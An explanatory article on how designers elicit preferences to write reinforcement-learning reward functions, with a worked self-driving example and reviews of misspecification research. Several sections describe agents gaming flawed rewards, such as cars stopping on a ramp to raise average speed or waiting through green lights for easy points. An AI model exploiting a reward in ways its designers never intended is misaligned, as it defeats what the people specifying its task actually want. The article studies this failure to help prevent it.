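# Preference elicitation for reward specification: how designers find out what they want an agent to do

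## Rewards, goals and preferences

Preference elicitation for reward specification is the work of finding out what a person wants an artificial agent to do, in enough detail to write it down as a score for the agent to maximise. It belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer, who may be a person or a team, chooses the rule that produces the rewards, then watches the trained agent and decides whether it does what they wanted. Often it doesn't. An agent can collect a very high score by behaving in a way its designer would never have asked for, because the rule left out something they care about.

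The worry about specifying the wrong goal is older than the field. In *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Van Roy (2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished for a golden touch and lost his food and his daughter to it. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued in 1960 that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first make sure they have given it the right purpose.

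### States, actions and returns

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps before the task ends. For a robot crossing a garden, a state might be the square it stands on, and an action a move to a neighbouring square. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows its policy from start to finish.

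The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates how discounting affects timing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by finishing early. If the length of the task is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can be 1. Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can produce many trajectories. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

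Designers rarely assign a number to every state one by one. They pick features, which are measured properties of behaviour (in a car, the minutes taken or the number of hard brakings), and give each feature a weight. A linear reward is the weighted sum:

$$R(\text{trajectory}) = w_1 \phi_1 + w_2 \phi_2 + \dots$$

where each $\phi$ is the amount of a feature in the trajectory and each $w$ is its weight. Suppose the garden robot's designer counts steps and squares of grass, and sets the weights at −1 per step and −2 per square of grass. The direct route takes 10 steps, 4 of them on grass, and scores −10 − 8 = −18. A detour along a dirt path takes 16 steps, touches no grass and scores −16, so the robot takes the detour. If she had set the grass weight at −1, the direct route would have scored −14 and won. The weights are exchange rates: they fix how many extra steps it is worth taking to spare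 a square of lawn. Anything the designer did not make into a feature has, in effect, a weight of zero, and the robot will trade away any amount of it for a single step.

### What the designer says, writes and would endorse

The reward function in an MDP determines the best behaviour, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the MDP does not specify where that function comes from. A person supplies the function, and it is easy to confuse what she says, what she writes and what she would endorse.

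A designer might state a goal in ordinary language, such as "get to the far side quickly and keep off the grass". The reward function she writes has to settle every trade-off that sentence leaves open, including how much time the agent must save to justify crossing a given amount of grass. The intended reward is the function that would reproduce the ranking of behaviours she would endorse if she could look at them all and think it over. Papers usually call the written reward the "proxy" and the intended reward the "true" reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the true reward as expressing the designer's preferences over outcomes, with the agent optimising an approximation because the true reward is too complex to write out.

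Chess is one of the few tasks in which rewards, goals and preferences nearly coincide. Van Roy's complete reward function is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one, and 0 for everything else. The player wants to protect her queen only because it helps her win, so protecting the queen needs no separate reward.

A designer's description of what she wants leaves some of it out. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prose instruction to an agent as a lossy copy of the intent behind it. The copy omits requirements the user never stated, constraints she took for granted, and alternatives she had already rejected without telling anyone.

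Designers can also lose part of what they want when they turn a task description into a reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides this process into steps. The designer distils the description into fundamental objectives, derives measurable variables from them, keeps a subset that takes few resources to measure as the terms of the reward, and then fits the weights by answering questions about trade-offs. If the designer misses an objective at the start, no variable will represent it later, and adjusting the weights cannot restore it. A reward function counts as human-aligned under the framework if it faithfully reflects the intended preferences over trajectories, which form the endorsed ranking, so a function can match the spoken goal word for word and still not be aligned.

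A written reward can seem correct for a long time before it fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt. On that terrain, her written reward and her intended reward recommend the same routes, so watching the robot would not reveal a mistake. If the robot encounters lava, the written reward assigns the lava an arbitrary value, while the intended reward would penalise it heavily.

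All this assumes that there is a single intended reward to find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) directly states the disputed assumption that the designer knows the true reward, though only implicitly. Reinforcement learning relies on a broader claim, the reward hypothesis, that maximising the sum of a numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sees a conflict wherever the method combines many individual desires into one function.

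### Preference elicitation

Decision theorists had a procedure for finding out how a person ranks outcomes long before robot designers needed one. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) describes preference elicitation as determining whether a decision maker prefers some events to others, and if so by how much. An ordering of outcomes shows which she prefers, but showing how much she prefers them requires numbers, called utilities. These must explain her choices between gambles, so that the gamble she takes is the one with the highest expected utility among those offered.

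Choices between lotteries can show how much better someone thinks one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. Any three ascending numbers can represent that ordering, but they don't show whether she thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the value of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the value of Bangkok is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. If it happened at a probability of 1/10 instead, the value of Bangkok would be 0.1.

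The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and none of her choices could show that one scale is right and the other wrong. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may report the same point of indifference even though one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

A reward function has to do more than rank outcomes, because an agent whose actions have uncertain results faces gambles at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two gambles. One gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. If the best outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble's average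 rises to 5 and it becomes the recommended choice.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that what reinforcement learning calls the return of a trajectory is its utility in utility theory. Eliciting the intended reward therefore means eliciting utilities over trajectories. Designers seldom have to consider lotteries, though. They usually compare two trajectories and say which they prefer, so information about how much they prefer it has to come from elsewhere.

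### Noisy choices

It comes from her inconsistency. People do not always pick the option they value more, and they slip more often when the options are close. The softmax choice model turns this into a formula. If options A and B have values $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta V_A}}{e^{\beta V_A} + e^{\beta V_B}}$$

where $\beta$ is the sensitivity. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the better option wins almost every time. Take two options whose values differ by 2, at sensitivity 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39, the person chooses the better one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%, and the worse one 12% of the time. Only the difference in value counts. Murphy's worked table has 88% and 12% for values of 6 and 4, a near-even 55% and 45% for 5.1 and 4.9, and practical certainty for 9 and 1.

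The same formula has several uses in this literature. Murphy applies it to an agent that tries out actions while it learns. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis apply it to the actions of someone whose preferences they want to infer, and Van Roy to a person's choice between two trajectory segments.

There is less agreement on how to define the "value" of a stretch of trajectory. Most work uses the sum of rewards along it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tests an alternative based on regret, roughly how far the stretch falls short of the best the agent could have done, and the regret model predicted people's preferences better. Van Roy argues that the sum may mislead because a person shown two paths that have not yet reached a treasure will prefer the one heading towards it, although neither has earned any reward. He describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues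 in which people compared clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent trained on the resulting reward climbed the ladder and stalled at the top, because people had approved of climbing as a step towards the key but the model had treated it as a goal in itself.

Christiano and colleagues popularised a way to infer a reward function from choices. As Van Roy describes it, this approach fits a single function, often a neural network, by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Bayesian updating instead assigns a probability to each of many candidate reward functions. The probabilities before the designer answers any questions are called the prior. After each answer, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescales the results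 to add up to one. These new probabilities are called the posterior.

Suppose the garden robot's grass weight is either −2 or −1, with even odds. The detour's total reward is 2 higher than the direct route's if the weight is −2, and 2 lower if it is −1. The designer picks the detour. At sensitivity 1, she would do that 88% of the time if the weight is −2 and 12% of the time if it is −1, so the posterior probability of −2 is 88%. If a separate comparison with the same gaps also favored −2, that probability would rise to about 98%.

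### Wrong rewards and poor learners

A robot that tramples the lawn may have a bad reward function, or it may have a good one that it failed to learn from. Murphy distinguishes these problems. He illustrates a bad reward with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because the user forgot to specify any constraints. His example of a good reward that is hard to learn from is a sparse one, which is zero for nearly every state and action, so the agent rarely gets feedback.

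The trampling robot's return under its written reward function distinguishes a training failure from a wrong reward. If the return is low, training has failed and a better algorithm may help, but if it is high, the reward is wrong and a better algorithm will only make the robot trample more efficiently. Knox and colleagues observe that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises. Marklund and colleagues add that an agent must be competent to do real damage with a wrong objective, since an untrained humanoid robot just falls over and lies there. Preference elicitation is a remedy for wrong rewards, and even perfect knowledge of what the designer wants doesn't help an agent that cannot learn to do it.

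Designers sometimes create a wrong reward while trying to help a slow learner. They add small bonuses for behaviour that looks like progress, a technique known as reward shaping. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In safe forms of shaping, the agent loses whatever it gained from entering a promising state when it leaves that state. But Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 had mixed shaping into the reward, with terms for such things as staying near the centre of the lane. They advise designers to write down the reward for what they want separately from the bonuses that are there only to speed up training.

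## A driving agent that meets its stated goals and fails its designer

Suppose a designer is writing a reward function for a self-driving car that will carry a passenger across a city and share the streets with cyclists. The car has three possible plans. On the patient plan, it waits behind each cyclist until there is room to overtake, and the trip takes 20 minutes. On the close-passing plan, it squeezes past three cyclists and arrives in 15 minutes. On the jerky plan, it gives cyclists plenty of room but accelerates into every gap, brakes hard six times, and arrives in 16 minutes. None of the plans involves a collision.

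### One journey under three rewards

If asked what she wanted, the designer would say that the car should reach its destination quickly without hitting anything. She writes this as a reward of −1 per minute and −1,000 per collision, trains the car and takes a ride in it. Then she revises the reward twice.

| Written reward | Patient | Close-passing | Jerky | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
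| −1 per minute, −1,000 per collision | −20 | −15 | −16 | Passes cyclists closely |
| As above, plus −5 per close pass | −20 | −30 | −16 | Drives jerkily |
| As above, plus −1 per hard braking | −20 | −30 | −22 | Drives patiently |

On the first ride, the car squeezes past the cyclists. Training has worked, since the car found the plan with the highest return, which meets both of her stated goals. But her reward has no penalty for close passes, so the car makes three of them to save five minutes.

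Having seen this, she decides she would rather arrive five minutes later. If $c$ is the penalty for each close pass, the reward agrees with her only when

$$-20 > -15 - 3c, \quad \text{so} \quad c > \tfrac{5}{3}.$$

Avoiding a close pass is therefore worth more than 1 minute 40 seconds of travel time to her. She sets the penalty at 5, though 2 or 50 would fit her judgement just as well.

With the new penalty, the jerky plan scores highest. It had scored −16 from the start, but she never saw it because the close-passing plan scored one point more. She again prefers the patient trip, so the penalty $b$ for each hard braking must satisfy −20 > −16 − 6$b$, which means $b$ must be more than 2/3, or 40 seconds. She sets it at 1, and the car drives patiently.

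Each round gave her a feature she had left out and a minimum weight for it. The patient trip at the end doesn't show that the weights are right. With a penalty of 2 per close pass instead of 5, the three plans would score −20, −21 and −22, and the car would still drive patiently. But if roadworks ruled out the patient plan, the car would brake hard with a penalty of 5 and squeeze past the cyclists with a penalty of 2. She has never compared those two plans, so nothing she has told the car settles which it should choose, although she may well have a strong opinion. Even with her final reward, the car would drive jerkily again if traffic stretched the patient trip beyond 22 minutes.

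### Average speed in place of commute time

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced a similar failure in a traffic simulator where cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a reinforcement learning policy controlled the acceleration of the rest. The true reward penalised long commutes and sharp acceleration, but the written reward used average velocity in place of commute time. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, so average velocity rose when nobody merged, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

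In a made-up example, 20 highway cars travel at 30 metres per second while another car stands still instead of merging, so the average speed is about 28.6. If that car merges and all 21 cars travel at 28, the average is lower. The written reward is therefore higher when the car never merges, even though its passenger never arrives.

Pan and colleagues sort mistakes in written rewards into three kinds:

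- **Misweighting** means having the right concerns in the wrong proportions. Our designer would have made this mistake if she had set the penalty for a close pass at 1. The close-passing plan would have scored −18 and still won.
- **Ontological misspecification** means capturing a concept with the wrong measure, such as using velocity for commute time.
- **Scope misspecification** means measuring over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

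The designer's actual mistake was to leave out close passes altogether. It most resembles the mistake in a pandemic simulation whose written reward ignored the political damage lockdowns cause. Pan and colleagues class that mistake as ontological.

They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. The largest policy networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. These were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope error. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer than wrong concepts. With an Atari reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks had no effect, but longer training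 did harm.

In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, because the agent's behaviour changes in kind once the network passes a certain size. On the merging task, their example of acceptable driving came from a network with a single hidden layer of four units. A designer who tested only that network would have had no warning of what a larger one would do. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. On the merging task with the velocity reward, two of their detectors scored 53% and 55% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and the best reached 71%.

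Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points in the game, which was the true reward. Because the researchers wrote both the true rewards and the flawed ones, their results show what a flawed reward can lead to, but not how often designers write one.

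### A correlation that breaks

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the written reward and the true one over 30 runs of each policy. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where training on the written reward lowered the true one. The exception was the merging task with the velocity reward, where the correlation was negative.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use correlation to define reward hacking, a common name for what we have been calling an exploit. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and ask how closely the written reward $\tilde{R}$ tracks the true reward $R$ in the states and actions that this policy visits:

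$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right]$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\mu$ are the average values of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. The written reward counts as a proxy if the correlation $r$ is greater than zero, which excludes cases such as a designer rewarding the exact opposite of what she wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

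In the merging task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when the cars drive like people. This need not conflict with the negative correlation Pan and colleagues found, which they measured in their own learning agents. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a reward can look right on human driving and still fail badly when an agent does stop there.

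A policy trained on average speed had a true reward of −57,380, about 25 times worse than the base policy's −2,280. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −930. The figures for the trained policies are medians over five training runs each.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. In their theory, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so it is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens. The best version of this method scored −1,150 on the merging task, which is better than the base policy and not far below a policy trained on the true reward.

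How well this would work for our designer depends on how the people around her drive. We can use her final reward to represent her judgement. If the base policy is patient driving, which scores −20, then the close-passing car at −30 and the jerky car at −22 are both hacking the reward. If most drivers in her city squeeze past cyclists, the base policy scores −30. The jerky car is then an improvement, so it doesn't count as hacking however much she dislikes it. Keeping the car close to that base policy would also do little to stop it from squeezing past cyclists.

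The definition also takes the true reward as given, and researchers don't always agree on what that is. Pan and colleagues, in their glucose experiment, treated the patient's health risk as the flawed reward and the cost of treatment as the true one, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but treated health as the true reward and based the flawed one mainly on the cost of insulin. An agent that saves money at the expense of health could therefore succeed by one paper's true reward and fail by the other's.

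### Published rewards that favour a crash

These experiments used deliberately wrong rewards, whereas Knox and colleagues examined rewards that researchers had tried to get right. They chose ten of the 19 papers in their review to study closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They used eight "sanity checks" that don't require training an agent on the reward function first, although one needs some trained behaviour to examine. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning.

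| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, mixed in with rewards for outcomes | Present in 13 of 19 publications, arguable in 2 more |
| Preference order | Trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 demands even the safety of a drunk teenage driver |
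| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing | Example: leaving out the passenger's comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Example: penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 author teams who described their process |
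| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | Only 1 of 10 papers gave a thorough description |

The shaped rewards encouraged behaviours such as overtaking, steering straight ahead and staying in the same lane. Each of these is sometimes the wrong thing to do. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team noticed that its racing car did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept it near the centre.

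Knox and colleagues argue that shaping terms differ from the features the designer cares about. If the weights are right, trading one of those features for another can leave a passenger better off, as when a slightly slower trip uses less fuel. But a car rewarded for staying near the centre of its lane may earn that reward while doing worse on everything else.

To test the order of preferences, they compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those scored the crash higher. Most of these seven gave the car points for distance or speed, and the points from half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

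The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowered the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scored 501, while staying parked scored 0. Another of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

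Our designer's reward passes this test. A car that sat parked for an hour would score −60, while a crash halfway through the patient trip would score −1,010.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can score a crash below staying parked and still favor driving when the risk of a crash is far too high. To find out how much risk the reward allows, Knox and colleagues use the method from the Cardiff and Bangkok example. They look for the probability of success, $p$, at which staying parked gets the same score as a gamble between a successful trip and a crash.

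One of the two rewards that ranked the crash last was for a car crossing an intersection. It charged 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and paid 1 for reaching the other side. Each step lasted 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimated that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waits for the 20-second limit to run out scores −1. The point of indifference is therefore

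$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835.$$

Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying put as long as at least 83.5% of crossings succeed, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the car could crash once every 0.11 kilometres and driving would still score higher.

On the same assumptions, the collision penalty would have to be about 90,000, instead of 10, to allow one crash per 1,000 kilometres. Few designers would pick a number that large if they just chose one that looked big.

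The most cautious of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their estimates depend on many assumptions about speeds, routes and time limits, but they would have to be very far off for the rewards to be acceptable.

Our designer should worry about this too. Her −1,000 makes a collision equivalent to 1,000 minutes of travel, or just under 17 hours. Under her reward, a plan that saves five minutes is worth taking if the chance of a collision is below 5/1,000, or one trip in 200. She probably finds that appalling, but she could not have learned this from her rides because none of her three plans involved a collision.

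A practical argument for small crash penalties is that large ones may teach an agent that the best policy is not to move, because it will crash constantly while it can barely steer. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several ways of training driving agents, reports that rewards made up only of penalties produced cars that hardly moved, and that a reward dominated by safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

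Knox and colleagues treat this as a problem with learning. They suggest starting training with a small collision penalty and raising it as the car improves, until it reaches its true value. Designers would have to work out that value first. One way is to express every outcome in money, since governments already do this for some of the most important ones. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

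### Trial and error

Every team that told Knox and colleagues how it designed its reward described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied. This may explain why the review found no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would have noticed them and patched the reward. It may also mean that the reward works only with the algorithm, training time and roads they tested.

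Our designer went through the same loop, but Knox and colleagues would probably approve. They accept changes to the reward when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what she wants, and she added the penalty for close passes because she realised that she cared about them. If she had cut the collision penalty to 10 because the car refused to leave its parking space, she would have been changing the task to suit the learner. To an observer, both changes would look like tuning a reward after a disappointing test. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of this habit when they wrote, but researchers have since run an experiment on it and studied how experts design driving rewards.

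### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Much of the practice that Knox and colleagues criticised continues. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists about 70 with a reward term for collisions and nearly 40 with a penalty for straying from the centre of the lane or the planned path. It describes the second as a safety term, though Knox and colleagues would mostly call it shaping.

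Terms like the ones our designer left out are much rarer. The survey lists five papers with a term for braking, four with a penalty for jerk (rapid changes in acceleration) and three with a term for distance from nearby obstacles. More papers, about 20, penalise abrupt or large steering movements, and one penalises near misses with pedestrians. Some of the simulated tasks may have no cyclists or passengers, so a missing term isn't always a mistake. But an agent trained on one of these rewards could easily behave like the car in our example if someone put it on a street with bicycles.

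Newer papers still add up hand-written reward terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards progress and speed, penalises distance from the centre of the lane, and adds a bonus or penalty when the drive ends. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines terms for speed, lane position and smooth steering, and gives −10 for an accident. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one agent with a long list of terms, including comfort and lane alignment, and another whose reward depends only on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, with comfort given a weight of zero.

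*Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the weights on distance from other road users, progress and comfort in a driving reward, and found only a minor effect on benchmark performance. Removing whole terms did noticeably more harm. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game. Changing the weights could make nearly all of the poor rewards correlate almost perfectly with a good one, but retraining an agent on the adjusted reward did not always fix its driving. Both results suggest that designers shouldn't expect to make up for a missing term by tuning the weights of the others. However, both papers measure success by performance on a benchmark or in a game, and a passenger might object to things that neither measures.

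Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that cars trained on a popular summed reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The reward gave a car points for matching a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car could stay stopped through the green and collect more easy points during the next red.

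Their alternative pays the car for completing its route and for nothing else:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car is breaking a rule, such as a speed limit. A collision ends the drive, and $T$ is a small extra penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights. A full route is worth only 100 points, so the car cannot get a higher total by waiting.

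This simpler reward was harder to learn from at first. Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions. With the usual 256 samples in each training update, the agent trained on their reward scored 21 and the one trained on the summed reward scored 34. With four times as many samples, their agent's score rose to 38, while the other's fell to 2 because it got stuck not driving on many routes. After a much longer training run, their agent reached 64.

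Their reward still fails Knox and colleagues' crash test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small on purpose, so that an agent still learning to drive would not lose points for trying, and a car that completes the route safely still earns 100. But the reward ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, which is the opposite of what people want from a car.

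Knox and colleagues had already pointed out another problem with route completion. One taxi service might always drop you halfway to your destination, while another takes you all the way on half of your trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both complete 50% of the route on average, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second.

Some researchers now have an AI model write the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares rewards from human experts with rewards from language models and from models that interpret images. One of the language-model methods revises its reward code using human feedback, so a person can still object to what the car does. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) instead has a model write the reward code and judges the result by how often the car completes its task, because the true driving reward is hard to obtain. By that measure, our designer had nothing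 to fix, because the patient car, the jerky car and the one that squeezed past three cyclists all reached the destination without a collision.

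## Why some preferences go unstated

The designer's first reward had no penalty for passing cyclists closely. She discovered the omission when she rode in the car, but not the reason for it, and at least five different reasons could have led to the same reward and the same ride. The reason determines how the preference could have been elicited beforehand. A single question might have been enough, or she might first have needed to learn a fact about the car, or someone else might have had to answer.

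| Why the preference is missing | The designer and the cyclists | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It was too obvious to say | She assumes that any car leaves room for a bicycle | Ask whether the car has to leave room. She says yes at once and wonders why anyone would ask |
| She never imagined the situation | She pictured a street with no bicycles on it | Ask her to describe the trip she had in mind. It has no cyclists in it |
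| She was wrong about the agent | She rewarded one of the car's two overtaking settings, thinking it was the wide one, and it was the narrow one | Ask her to predict what the car will do. She gets it wrong, and changes the reward herself when she hears the truth |
| She had not formed the preference | She has never considered how many minutes a cyclist's comfort is worth | Ask about the same trade-off in several equivalent ways. Her answers disagree |
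| It belongs to someone else | She doesn't mind passing half a metre from a bicycle | Ask the cyclist, who does mind |

A preference can go unstated for more than one of these reasons. A designer who never pictured cyclists may also not know how much delay she would accept for their sake.

### Too obvious to say

Designers leave some of their preferences unstated as too obvious, because they can't imagine anyone doing the task without satisfying them. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea and would never think to specify that it must contain water. Asking whether tea is all she wants won't help, because as far as she knows she has left nothing out. But if the robot asks whether she would mind tea made without water, she will immediately give the right answer.

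The hard part is knowing which facts to ask the user about, because a task can go wrong in endless ways. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot takes its list of facts from a plan that the user describes. Suppose she tells it to climb a ladder, fetch the good tea leaves and brew them. The robot can't climb, so it can't follow the plan, but it can still work out what she expects to be true at the end: there will be tea, the leaves will be good ones, and the robot will have used a ladder. Her real goal must be among those facts, so the robot only has to ask about them.

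In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (AAAI 2026), Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues list goals a user may have left unstated, without a plan from the user. In their example, a tourist asks a robot for a route to an art museum. He wants to see the city centre on the way, but he doesn't mention it because he doesn't know about the metro and thinks every route goes through the centre. Some of the roads are closed, so the robot sends him by metro and he doesn't see the centre.

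They call a state a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. The city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city, though not on the robot's map. The robot doesn't know exactly what his picture looks like, or which of its bottlenecks he cares about, so it goes through three steps:

1. It considers a range of models that the user might have in mind and finds the bottlenecks in each. To test a state, it makes passing through that state cost more than the goal is worth. If the goal is worth 1 and the state costs 2, every path through the state scores below zero. A best score above zero therefore means that there is a way round, and the state isn't a bottleneck.
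2. It works out which combinations of these bottlenecks it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit all of them, it does so and asks nothing.
3. If it can't, it asks about the ones it has no way to reach, and then picks any further questions so that it asks as few as possible on average.

Tulli and colleagues prove that no other strategy needs fewer questions on average. If the robot can't reach the city centre, it must eventually find out whether the tourist wants to see it, because no plan will satisfy him if he does.

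Our designer's omission could have the same structure. If she thinks every trip past a cyclist includes waiting for a wide gap, then waiting is a bottleneck in her mental model. Since the car can wait, this method would have made it do so without asking her. But the method would also have taken the car through things she thought were unavoidable but would love to avoid, such as a traffic jam on the ring road.

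In simulated mazes of 64 squares, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. It saved no questions in a layout of four connected rooms. The computation took about five minutes even on these small grids.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single question and one that asked either 5 or 22, depending on the task. When asked which they would rather buy, 37 chose the robot with one question. This shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but not that the single question found out what they wanted, because the experiment assigned participants their goals. The method also assumes that people answer correctly, yet participants chose the answer that matched the best way of doing the task only 68% of the time. Tulli and colleagues think this happened because people's picture of the task differed from the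 robot's, which is the problem they set out to solve, but it could equally mean that people sometimes get these questions wrong.

### Never imagined

A designer may leave a preference unstated because it seems too obvious to mention. She still has an expectation, which the agent fails to meet. But she has no expectation about a situation she never imagined. Alice, for example, planned for grass and dirt, but her robot encountered lava. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that people also ignore events they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

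A designer can't list situations she hasn't thought of, so someone or something else has to supply them. If she is designing a self-driving car, a map of the city's cycle routes might be enough to make her think of cyclists. Once she has a situation in front of her, she can usually work out what she wants from things she already cares about. For example, she may never have considered whether the car should overtake a cyclist carrying a child in heavy rain, but she can quickly decide that it should stay behind.

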